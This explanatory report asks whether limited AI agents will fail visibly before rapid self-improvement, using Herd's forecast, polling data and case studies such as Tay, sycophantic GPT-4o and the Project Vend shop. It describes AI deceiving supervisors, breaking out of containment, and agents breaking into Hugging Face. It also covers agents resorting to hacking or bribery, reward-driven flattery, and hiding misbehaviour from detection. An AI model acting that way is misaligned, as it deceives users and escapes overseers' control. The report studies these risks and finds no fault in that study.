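# Would limited AI systems fail visibly before rapid self-improvement, and how long would the interval be?

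## What a warning shot is and how the interval would be measured

Seth Herd, an AI alignment researcher, wrote in a comment on Steven Byrnes's essay *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that he hopes AI systems able to learn from experience will "learn badly before they learn well", so that people grasp the danger while the systems are still weak. Byrnes expects almost no such stage, because he thinks the decisive kind of AI will do little of note until it is nearly superhuman.

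Both men have in mind something beyond the AI now in wide use. Current products rest mostly on language models, programs that learn patterns from an enormous body of text and produce text or code. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers inside it, which normally stay fixed after release. Companies increasingly run language models as agents, systems that take a series of actions with tools, such as a browser or a payroll program, to reach a goal. An agent can be good enough for millions of people to use and still be unreliable because its memory, reasoning or learning is weak. Such an agent can fairly be called a "useful but limited system". The larger fear is that a system so capable that nobody can correct it afterwards will be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals or uses methods its developers or users did not intend.

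Societies usually make a new technology safe by using it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this "observe and mitigate", which means releasing the technology in stages, watching for harm, and tightening safeguards where harm appears. The paper recommends the method for most risks but rejects it for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, where the first clear observation might be the catastrophe itself. A smaller failure that resembles the catastrophe, and precedes it by long enough, would make the method partly usable for these harms.

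### What counts as a warning shot

A warning shot is a visible AI failure, short of irreversible catastrophe, that is evidence of a larger danger to come. Writers on AI safety use the term more loosely. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces it to a 2019 article by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and records two usages, a broad one that covers any AI-caused event that raises concern and a narrow one that requires a disaster, such as one causing mass death. An AI system that is caught trying to break out of its safeguards before it does harm is a warning shot only in the broad sense. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a survey of cases from other technologies, reserves "warning shot" for global catastrophes and calls the wider class "warning signs", but notes that people use all these terms inconsistently.

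Others define the term by its effect on an audience. In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) asked for events that would change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who were then sceptical of existential risk from AI. One reply pointed out that this is a high bar, because COVID-19 would probably fail it as a warning about pandemics.

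Defining a warning by the reaction to it is also circular. Gwern's *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", so someone who promises to worry once one occurs has promised only to be convinced by whatever convinces him. Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users. People found the threats funny because Sydney had no means of carrying them out, Microsoft patched the behaviour, and the episode became a joke. People can also be alarmed by events that have little bearing on the risk. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease among the events that turned Europeans against genetically modified crops, though it rates the disease's relevance to those crops as low. Since alarm does not reliably track the evidence, it is better to define the warning by the evidence and to treat recognition as a separate step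 that takes time and may never happen.

### Four kinds of event

If an agent deletes a company's customer records because it mistakes them for a test copy, that is an accident caused by incompetence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes accidents as harm that comes about without anyone realising the consequences, whereas in misalignment the system knowingly acts against its developers' intent. Accidents are poor evidence about later systems, because developers try to supply the missing ability or information in the next model. But accidents may still continue. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measured how much models' errors vary unpredictably rather than lean consistently in one direction. On easy questions, this unpredictability fell as models grew. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though the rise was noisy. If that pattern holds, stronger systems will still make mistakes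 on tasks at the limit of their ability, and those tasks will be more consequential. Accidents are better evidence that companies deploy systems before they are reliable.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post that grades possible warnings against a list of criteria, includes an example of misuse by people. In a 2025 hacking operation, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, carried out most of the work on its own. This is good evidence that more capable tools will allow worse attacks, but it shows very little about what a system would do without a hostile person directing it. According to the post, the usual response to such attacks will probably be to use more AI for defence.

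Another kind of warning shot is misaligned behaviour in a test. For example, researchers give a model a simulated job and an opportunity to deceive its supervisors, and the model deceives them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, expects developers to try to trigger such tendencies in contained settings and counts the results as warning shots. The results bear on later systems because they are evidence about training methods that developers reuse from one model to the next. However, a sceptic can blame the set-up. Gwern foresees the complaint that the experimenter induced the behaviour with an elaborate prompt, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which asks how researchers might stage convincing warnings, notes that evidence some people find compelling leaves others unmoved.

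Misaligned behaviour that nobody staged is not open to that complaint and is the strongest evidence of the four. Carlsmith names lying to humans, breaking out of containment and gaining unauthorised access to resources as signs that should worry people a great deal. He does not count a language model that merely gives false information. He also expects fewer such incidents as systems become more capable, whether or not their goals have improved, because a more capable system can better predict which behaviour people will detect. A fall in incidents could therefore mislead observers into thinking that the early misbehaviour came from limited ability and that progress has fixed it.

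Real events can be hard to classify. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many people saw this as real-world misalignment. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, blames reckless engineering, because OpenAI took an ordinary kind of agent, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and contained it poorly. How much we can learn from the episode about the next generation of systems depends on which explanation is right.

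The sorting also exposes a difficulty for Herd, because a clumsy learner's public failures would mostly be accidents, which carry over least well to capable successors. His hope depends instead on onlookers seeing that the same system is getting better.

### Three limits on current systems

The limits behind such failures, such as limited memory, are easiest to see in ordinary use. For example, a man planning a wedding might tell an assistant at the start that the bride is allergic to nuts. Many hours of messages later, that message is no longer in the text the model can see, and the assistant suggests an almond cake.

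Weak reasoning shows up as a poor judgement in the middle of a long task. For example, an agent arranging a family's move abroad compares prices and fills in every form correctly, but pays for non-refundable flights before anyone has a visa. It makes this mistake despite having all the facts it needs, and each later step builds on it.

The third limit is continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience gained after release. For example, a bookkeeper might correct an agent that filed a supplier's invoices under the wrong account and explain why, but the agent makes the same mistake the next week. A new employee would have learned from the correction. Persistent memory, which is information that a system keeps from one session to the next, can help if the agent saves the correction as a note and later consults it, but a note about one supplier falls short of a better grasp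 of bookkeeping. This report later considers how far technical forms of learning can close that gap.

### Takeoff, and two routes to rapid self-improvement

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, at whatever speed. Carlsmith separates out other things the word often implies, such as that the change is fast in calendar time, breaks with earlier trends, or leaves one group far ahead of everyone else. The word may also imply that the change is driven by AI helping to develop better AI, which may or may not involve a single system repeatedly improving itself. None of these guarantees the others, so a takeoff can be fast and still continue an existing trend. "Foom" is old slang for the extreme case, in which a system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months.

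Rapid self-improvement means that AI systems speed up the development of better AI so much that years of progress take months or less. This is closest to what Carlsmith calls an intelligence explosion, which does not require any one system to rewrite itself. He cautions that feedback loops can also die out, and that anyone who expects an explosion should explain why this loop would not.

Rapid self-improvement could happen in two ways, which writers often conflate. One is AI-run AI research, in which copies of a model write the code, run the experiments and train a successor, which then does the same work better. No individual copy has to learn anything lasting, because the gains go into the next model. The other is fast learning, in which a single system picks up whatever skill it needs, including AI design, by study and practice. Byrnes argues for the second by comparing it to people. Some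 eight billion humans share basically one brain design, and a human who wants to take up industrial design can learn it without anyone first developing a new kind of brain.

Byrnes illustrates the contrast by asking how an AI would come to run a restaurant. He says a researcher who thinks in terms of language models will propose a project, such as collecting emails and files from many successful owners and training on them, or building a simulated restaurant for practice. Human owners don't learn the trade that way. A commenter on the essay saw no important difference, since both processes end with an AI that can run a restaurant. Byrnes replied that such projects are often slow or expensive, and sometimes impossible because the data do not exist. He seems right that the difference matters, at least for speed.

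The route to rapid self-improvement also affects the warnings. The research route needs staff, computers and many intermediate models, all of which leave traces that a developer, and perhaps outsiders, can measure. It may also get under way while the familiar limits persist. Thousands of supervised copies of a model that forgets a nut allergy might still speed up a laboratory's work, so the mistakes the public sees would not show how near rapid self-improvement is. On the fast-learning route, overcoming the limit on learning could itself set off the acceleration. Herd agrees with Byrnes that an efficient learner could improve rapidly with little warning. He hopes for a period when systems can learn but still do it poorly.

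### The interval and usable time

Let $t_F$ be the date of the first widely seen failure of a useful but limited system. Let $t_R$ be the date on which rapid self-improvement starts at the internal frontier, meaning among the most capable systems a developer has, including those it has not released. The interval is

$$I = t_R - t_F.$$

People cannot use all of it. They need some time $r$ to recognise the failure as a warning and a further time $a$ to act on it, so the usable time is

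$$U = I - r - a.$$

In a hypothetical case, rapid self-improvement appears to start 18 months after the first widely seen failure. Recognition takes 3 months and action takes 9, which leaves 6 months to spare. But if observers dated the start, $t_R$, by watching public models that trail the internal frontier by 4 months, it actually came 4 months earlier than they thought. The interval was therefore 14 months, which leaves only 2 to spare.

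The figures are made up, but this kind of lag exists. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the large AI companies work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months in advance.

Twelve months for recognition and action together would be quick by historical standards. Among the cases AI Impacts collected, the United States passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after scientists announced the ozone hole, and they were helped by researchers' earlier predictions of the damage. The Tuskegee syphilis study became public in 1972, and Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974. If $r$ and $a$ came to two years, an 18-month interval would end 6 months before the response was ready. Carlsmith notes that some responses are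 much faster, such as a company recalling a product. He also warns against counting a patch as a solution. A developer that penalises a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect, so $a$ should run until the underlying problem has a remedy.

Both dates are open to dispute. $t_F$ is hard to fix because failures may accumulate so gradually that no single one stands out, which *Warning shots for AI existential risk* likens to boiling a frog. Moving $t_F$ back six months, to a failure that nobody heeded, does not change the usable time $U$, because the interval and the recognition time both grow by six months. An error in $t_R$ changes $U$ by the full size of the error, and $t_R$ is the hardest date for outsiders to observe.

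"We will get a warning" can mean that the failure comes first ($t_R - t_F > 0$) or that enough time follows it ($t_R - t_F > r + a$). *Warning shots for AI existential risk* makes a similar distinction when it grades an event as "likely" and as "timely". *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues against assuming that people will do what is needed because smaller disasters will precede a big one.

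Evidence that limited systems would fail visibly first may not show how long the interval would be. Google DeepMind's paper assumes that AI capabilities do not usually jump by large amounts, and infers that the risks it covers should not take people by surprise. This supports the view that visible failures would come first, but it does not establish how many months the interval would last, because steady progress can still be very quick. Someone could accept everything Herd says about clumsy agents and still expect them to fail in public in March and rapid self-improvement to be under way by September.

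## Seth Herd's forecast of incompetent agents in wide use

In November 2025 Herd published a scenario called "A country of alien idiots in a datacenter". It describes a near future in which agents have gone from useless to merely incompetent. A child called Nora has an AI friend on her phone, her mother complains about her new AI colleagues, and everyone they know has met somebody who fears losing a job to AI. Herd expects many of the details to be wrong, but he is fairly sure of the main claim, that the public will become frightened early enough to change how people try to make AI safe.

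Herd expects agents to become worth deploying while they are still unreliable. Firms that make money from them in one job will try them in harder ones, where the agents will make more mistakes than tests predicted because real customers and websites do things no tester thought of. People who look into a mistake will find what seems to be a plan with a goal behind it, and they will react as they would to a strange creature rather than a broken tool. Alarm will therefore spread while agents still cannot do a whole job without help, let alone improve themselves. Herd compares the speed of this change in attitudes to the change in attitudes to COVID between February and March 2020.

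### Why firms would push agents past their competence

According to the Peter Principle, firms promote people who do their jobs well, so people rise until they reach a job they do badly and stay there. Herd expects firms to use agents in a similar way, for tasks just beyond those the agents can do reliably, so agents will often look incompetent even while they improve. A hotel chain, for example, might start an agent on questions about breakfast, then let it take bookings, then refunds. By the time the agent handles refunds well, the chain has moved it on to disputes over double-booked ballrooms, which it can't yet handle reliably.

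One commenter objected that the Peter Principle depends on facts about people that do not hold for software. A firm does not have to reward a language model with a promotion, so a model that does one job well can keep doing it indefinitely. The firm can also withdraw a model that fails a trial without hurt feelings or disruption.

Herd replied that he was thinking of agents spreading to new kinds of task. Once someone makes money from agents in one trade, others will try similar agents in a related trade that is probably a bit harder. He also doubted that firms would always withdraw a poor agent. An agent that does "even 50% of the work" might be worth keeping despite mistakes that embarrass its owner. Managers who have dismissed their staff may also prefer patching the agent to rehiring everyone and admitting the error.

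The first half of this reply seems right, since it needs only ordinary imitation between competitors. The second half depends on the money.

### When an unreliable agent still pays

Suppose a firm uses an agent to process refund claims. Each claim the agent handles correctly saves the firm $v$ compared with paying an employee, and each failure costs $c$ to put right. If the agent fails on a share $p$ of claims, the firm's average gain per claim is

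$$(1-p)v - pc,$$

which falls to zero at a break-even failure rate of

$$p^* = \frac{v}{v+c}.$$

Let $v$ be $10 and $c$ be $40. The break-even failure rate is then 20%. An agent that fails on 10% of claims gains the firm $5 a claim, while one that fails on half of them loses $15 a claim, and the firm would drop it, as the commenter expected. A half-competent agent breaks even only if a failure costs no more than $10, which could happen if a clerk glances at each decision and throws out the bad ones. Herd says his agents are useful mainly with supervision or where little is at stake, but failures that a clerk catches for a few dollars are unlikely to frighten anyone.

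The result changes when other people bear part of the cost. If the firm pays only a share $s$ of the cost of each failure, its break-even rate becomes $v/(v+sc)$. If customers absorb three-quarters of the $40, in money they never get back and hours on the phone, the firm's cost per failure drops to $10 and its break-even rate rises from 20% to 50%. An agent that fails on 40% of claims now earns the firm $2 a claim and costs customers an average of $12. The firm and its customers together lose $10 a claim, yet the firm has no financial reason to stop. At 10,000 claims a month, 4,000 customers a month have a grievance against an AI system. Herd's forecast is strongest here, because the failures that firms have least reason to prevent are also the ones that outsiders see. If courts made the firm pay in full, the break-even rate would return to 20%.

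Reluctance to rehire matters less. If rebuilding the old department would cost the equivalent of $3 a claim, a firm that bears the full cost of failures would keep the agent until the firm was losing more than $3 a claim. This raises the threshold only from 20% to 26%.

These averages leave out rare disasters. Suppose one claim in 10,000 ends with the agent publishing customers' bank details, at a cost of $50,000. That adds $5 to the average cost of a claim, which cancels the gain from the agent that fails 10% of the time. A trial of 500 claims has only about a 5% chance of including such a disaster, but a firm that processes 10,000 claims a month should expect one every month. So wide use would reveal failures that tests missed even if real claims were no harder than test claims. Herd says real claims are harder, in which case tests would miss even more.

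### Whether people would see a plan behind the mistake

Herd gives the example of an alarming failure in which an agent offers kickbacks to win a sale between two companies. He also expects agents to try hacking, theft and manipulation to do what their users asked. These would be sensible methods if the agents were competent enough to get away with them. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, so an investigator could read the plan. Even when a reviewer stops the agent in time, someone at the firm may tell a journalist.

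Cases like these combine poor judgement with misalignment, so they are better evidence about later systems than plain accidents. But Herd also expects people to mistake incompetence for misalignment. He concedes that these mistakes would cause less worry about later systems if people followed the logic closely, because a superintelligent system would not be incompetent and so would not go wrong for the same reasons. He thinks people will stay worried anyway, and that they should, because other arguments for the danger are sound. He is predicting how people will react, and much of the alarm he foresees would be a response to events with little bearing on the larger risk.

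Incompetent agents may also lead people to dismiss AI. Herd acknowledges that clumsy agents give people a comfortable excuse to believe that AI will never take their jobs. Another commenter noted that people readily laugh at a language model's terrible chess and decide that the whole field is a sham. Herd says he has not settled why incompetence should cause alarm rather than dismissal. He adds that people would probably see narrow, specialised agents as tools. In September 2026 Axios wrote that most people found AI only modestly useful, a cleverer kind of search engine, while many of its builders feared that it could destroy humanity.

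Some failures never come to light. In *Slopworld 2035*, a fictional scenario about mediocre AI, a company's bot regularly bungles customers' building plans. The company secretly hires low-paid workers in India to take over whenever a customer gets frustrated, and the public is impressed. Ordinary errors are harder to hide. In a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 53.3% of respondents said they had personally come across AI making things up. But a chatbot's false answer is much less serious than a bribe, and people may become blasé as they get used to false answers.

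### What the polls measured

Americans were wary of AI before Herd's scenario could unfold. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a December 2025 Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, had earlier found that nearly three-quarters of adults favoured slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. The institute had an interest in that result, but the Fox News poll also found that most voters preferred caution.

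Tracking whether attitudes then changed requires the same pollster to ask the same question at different times, and Our World in Data points out that long-run data of this kind are rare. Comparing results from different pollsters can mislead badly. A Fox News poll from January 2026, cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 59% said AI was moving too quickly. YouGov (2026) found 71% in May, and in late September Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported 64% from an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults. The samples and questions differed, so it would be rash to conclude that opinion rose by 12 points and then fell by 7.

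Several pollsters did repeat their own questions:

- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March, asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. A second Quinnipiac University Poll release with the same title repeated the question in September.
- Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) used a similar question about harm and good but also offered "equal amounts" as an answer. Gallup surveyed 3,270 adults in May.
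- Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.
- YouGov asked whether the effects of AI on society would be positive or negative, first in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with 1,122 adult citizens, and then in YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), with 1,133.
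- Reuters/Ipsos asked about AI's impact on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* carried its September results, from 1,277 adults.

| Pollster | Answer | Earlier | Later | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | More harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | +11 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | More harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | −2 |
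| Gallup | More harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) | +8 |
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) | +2 |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat positive effects on society | 32% (August 2025) | 26% (January 2026) | −6 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | +3 |

Current opinion is clearer than the trend. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with randomly recruited samples and found more negative than positive views in all five, despite differences in question wording.

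Attitudes toward AI soured between spring 2025 and spring 2026, though not on every measure. Gallup found a rise in the share of people who saw more harm than good, but this only returned it to about its 2023 level of 40%. The changes in the Pew and Reuters/Ipsos figures could be sampling error. Pew's big shift came much earlier, when the share more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. ChatGPT was new then, and the AI most people had encountered was a chatbot.

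Most of this change is hard to attribute to failing agents. The Quinnipiac figures had stopped rising by March 2026, four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the September poll found no further increase. That question was about daily life, so it could miss a growing fear of catastrophe. In the same September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but this single figure doesn't show whether concern had grown. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked the same core questions twice in 2026, but the second survey closed on 19 July, too soon to show much reaction to the break-in.

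Jobs are a better candidate. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% between April 2025 and March 2026, a larger increase than in the share who expected harm. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that the share who foresaw fewer jobs over 20 years rose from 64% to 71% between 2024 and 2026. Among adults under 30, Gallup found that the share who believed AI does more harm than good rose 11 points in one year, and the share who believed it will cut jobs rose 13 points.

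People also have grievances about AI other than job loss. Balara (2026) reported an April 2026 Fox News poll in which 63% of voters said AI hurt privacy and 13% said it helped. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 65% of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and 72% of those opponents gave electricity costs as a reason. In one poll that RealClearPolling described, 29% named electricity prices as their biggest concern and 21% named job loss.

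Two further results fit badly with the idea that visible incompetence turned people against AI. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, only 21% trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time, but that share had barely changed since April 2025. And while Americans came to like AI less, fewer of them told Gallup in 2026 than in 2023 that AI was worse than humans at driving or at giving medical and financial advice.

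By autumn 2026, many Americans were worried about rogue AI agents. In an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, which The Pulse of NH covered in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. But when respondents to the September Quinnipiac University Poll had to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents.

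The July break-in probably contributed to these worries, but nobody can separate its effect from that of AI researchers' warnings in September. According to Axios, the backlash had until then centred on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. Then an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI could end humanity, which drew 142 million views on X. After the same warnings, YouGov reported growing worry in Britain too, in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. A good deal of the persuasion in September therefore came from people who build AI, rather than from agents' blunders as in Herd's scenario.

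Herd fears that alarm may split the public instead of uniting it, and polls show some sign of this. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with that worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at about 46% between late 2024 and August 2026, but Democrats' confidence fell from 56% to 44% and Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%. The parties differ less on regulation. In the same survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted it to be strict.

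### The time the scenario needs

Herd's most damaging concession is that a developer may be finishing a misaligned system capable of taking over while the public watches clumsy agents. One commenter thought this likely because governments would restrict the strongest models for national security. The restricted models would probably be dangerous by the time incompetent agents were in public use, and faster progress would widen the gap between them. Herd agreed that the argument depends on the size of this gap. If it is wide, he wrote, public concern would be almost useless, though it might make the people in charge a little more cautious.

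Another commenter compared the scenario with *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. By August 2027 in that forecast, the public is already extremely hostile to AI, and OpenBrain's approval is minus 40%. The commenter asked what evidence there was that more hostility would slow anything down. Herd answered that human-level AI takes somewhat longer to arrive in his scenario, so people spend much more time around agents.

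With this answer, the argument depends more on time than on public opinion. The public is angry in both stories, but only Herd's might leave enough time for that anger to lead to laws. His forecast needs the limits on agents' memory, reasoning and learning to last that long, yet he reports that developers were making progress on all three in late 2025. The progress that makes agents good enough to deploy widely also shortens the period in which people can learn from their failures.

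The polls strengthen the commenter's doubt, because support for caution was widespread from the start. Eight in ten voters favoured careful development in December 2025, and in September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The Straits Times noted that month that calls for federal action had so far produced little.

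Herd accepts that regulation may come too late to matter much. He hopes, more modestly, that the people deciding whether to release the first really dangerous system will have friends and relatives who think releasing it is reckless, and that far more money will have gone into safety research. He is unsure of this too, because developers under attack may stop listening.

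## Public failures of systems with weak memory, reasoning or learning

Herd's argument depends on limited systems failing publicly and staying limited long enough for people to respond. Companies have released such systems for about a decade, so past failures offer a partial check on both points. The best-documented failures include those of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, an update to ChatGPT, an AI-run shop, and an agent that deleted a researcher's email.

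### Tay and its teachers

Tay was a Twitter chatbot that imitated the conversational style of a 19-year-old woman. It was of modest use to Microsoft, which wanted it for research on conversation, and to users, who could banter with it. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes a promise on Tay's website that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. According to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, Tay used people's replies to refine its model of conversation.

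Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016. Within 24 hours, Twitter users had it publicly posting racist, sexist and xenophobic abuse, and Microsoft then took it offline. Tay's weak point was learning, since it could pick up new things to post but had no good way to assess whether they were worth posting.

Some of Tay's abusive tweets involved no learning, although Tay is the best-known case of an AI learning badly in public. *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, 2016) reported that a user could tweet "repeat after me" and Tay would post whatever came next. It is unclear how much of the abuse was copied this way and how much was learned.

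People also disagreed about the lesson. Peter Lee, a vice-president at Microsoft Research, said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this attack, which makes Tay a security failure. Harvard's account draws a lesson about data, that a learning system is only as good as what it learns from. The journalist Madhumita Murgia, quoted in Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, blamed the technology and warned that this was "only the beginning".

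Of the four systems, Tay is closest to the clumsy learner Herd hopes for, because Microsoft meant it to improve through contact with the public. But the company withdrew it before anyone found out whether it could learn well.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people at the expense of being honest with them. It flattered users, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many of them relied on it for deeply personal advice.

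OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update with an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users had given to answers. In this kind of training, the model writes answers, the developer scores them, and the training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. GPT-4o did not change as people talked to it, so the weak learning was in OpenAI's training process, which used a poor measure of answer quality.

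A made-up example shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the main reward signal scores a frank answer 8 and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings score the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If users' ratings carry a weight of $w$ and the main signal carries the rest, the total scores are

$$\text{frank} = 8 - 3w, \qquad \text{flattering} = 5 + 4w.$$

When $w$ is 20%, the frank answer scores 7.4 and the flattering answer scores 5.8. Once $w$ passes 3/7, or about 43%, the flattering answer scores higher, and further training makes flattery more common. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if each signal is sensible by itself.

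OpenAI's explanation is similar but involves more changes. The update altered how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory did so in general. The case is therefore mainly about learning, with memory at most an aggravating factor.

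Tests before release did not catch the update's sycophancy. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, as would be expected if it flattered them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' approval.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

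*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with personality or honesty block a launch. It also conceded that its tests would miss some problems and that real use would reveal some of these. This is another example of "observe and mitigate", which worked quickly here because OpenAI could restore the old version.

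### A shop that lost money and then mostly stopped

Project Vend is the best of the four cases for measuring improvement, because the same organisations ran the same sort of business before and after. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, ordered from a wholesaler and dealt with customers through Slack, a workplace messaging program. The shop's history was too long for the model to take in at once, so Claudius kept notes.

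Claudius was useful in some ways. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the report on the first phase, says it quickly found suppliers for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk and refused requests for harmful goods. But it was bad at making money:

- A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. Claudius said it would keep the request in mind.
- It told customers for a while to send payments to an account that did not exist.
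- It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss.
- It charged $3 for a drink that staff could get free from the fridge next to it, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

The first phase lasted a month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money*. Anthropic published a graph of the shop's value but did not state the total loss. The value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes.

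Claudius's reasoning and memory both failed, most clearly in its handling of discounts. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When an employee questioned this, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days, even though it had a tool for keeping notes.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic never found out what caused this or exactly how it ended.

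Anthropic's staff saw these failures first, and the public learned of them when the company published its report in June 2025. Anthropic thought that better tools and instructions would fix many of them, and that AI middle managers were plausibly on the way. It noted that such an agent would not have to be perfect, only competitive with people at a lower cost in some cases. Herd expects firms to deploy unreliable agents for the same reason.

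Anthropic's second report, *Project Vend* (2025), followed on 18 December. By then the shop rarely had a week in which it lost money, and it had expanded to New York and London. The second report came about six months after the first, and eight and a half months after the blue blazer incident. Both figures only roughly measure how long the shop took to improve, because Anthropic kept changing the set-up and did not clearly separate the phases.

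Many things changed at once, so it is hard to say which of them helped. The developers moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and rewrote its instructions. They gave it customer records, a web browser, reminders and the cost of each item. They also added one agent for custom merchandise and another, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Anthropic thought one of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request. It also helped that customers had begun to tire of pestering Claudius for deals.

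The chief executive may have done more harm than good. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up the revenue entirely. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic concluded that they shared many of the same blind spots. The same problem could affect other plans to have one AI supervise another.

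Claudius also remained easy to fool. It and Seymour Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such deals. When somebody reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a security job at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Anthropic then invited *Wall Street Journal* journalists to test the system, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that they talked it into giving away its entire stock.

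Andon Labs soon gave an agent called Luna a harder job, running a shop in San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 with Luna running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model than either phase of Project Vend had used. Luna found decorators, interviewed applicants and wrote a staff handbook. But it forgot to schedule anyone for opening day, although it persuaded one employee to come in at the last minute, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).

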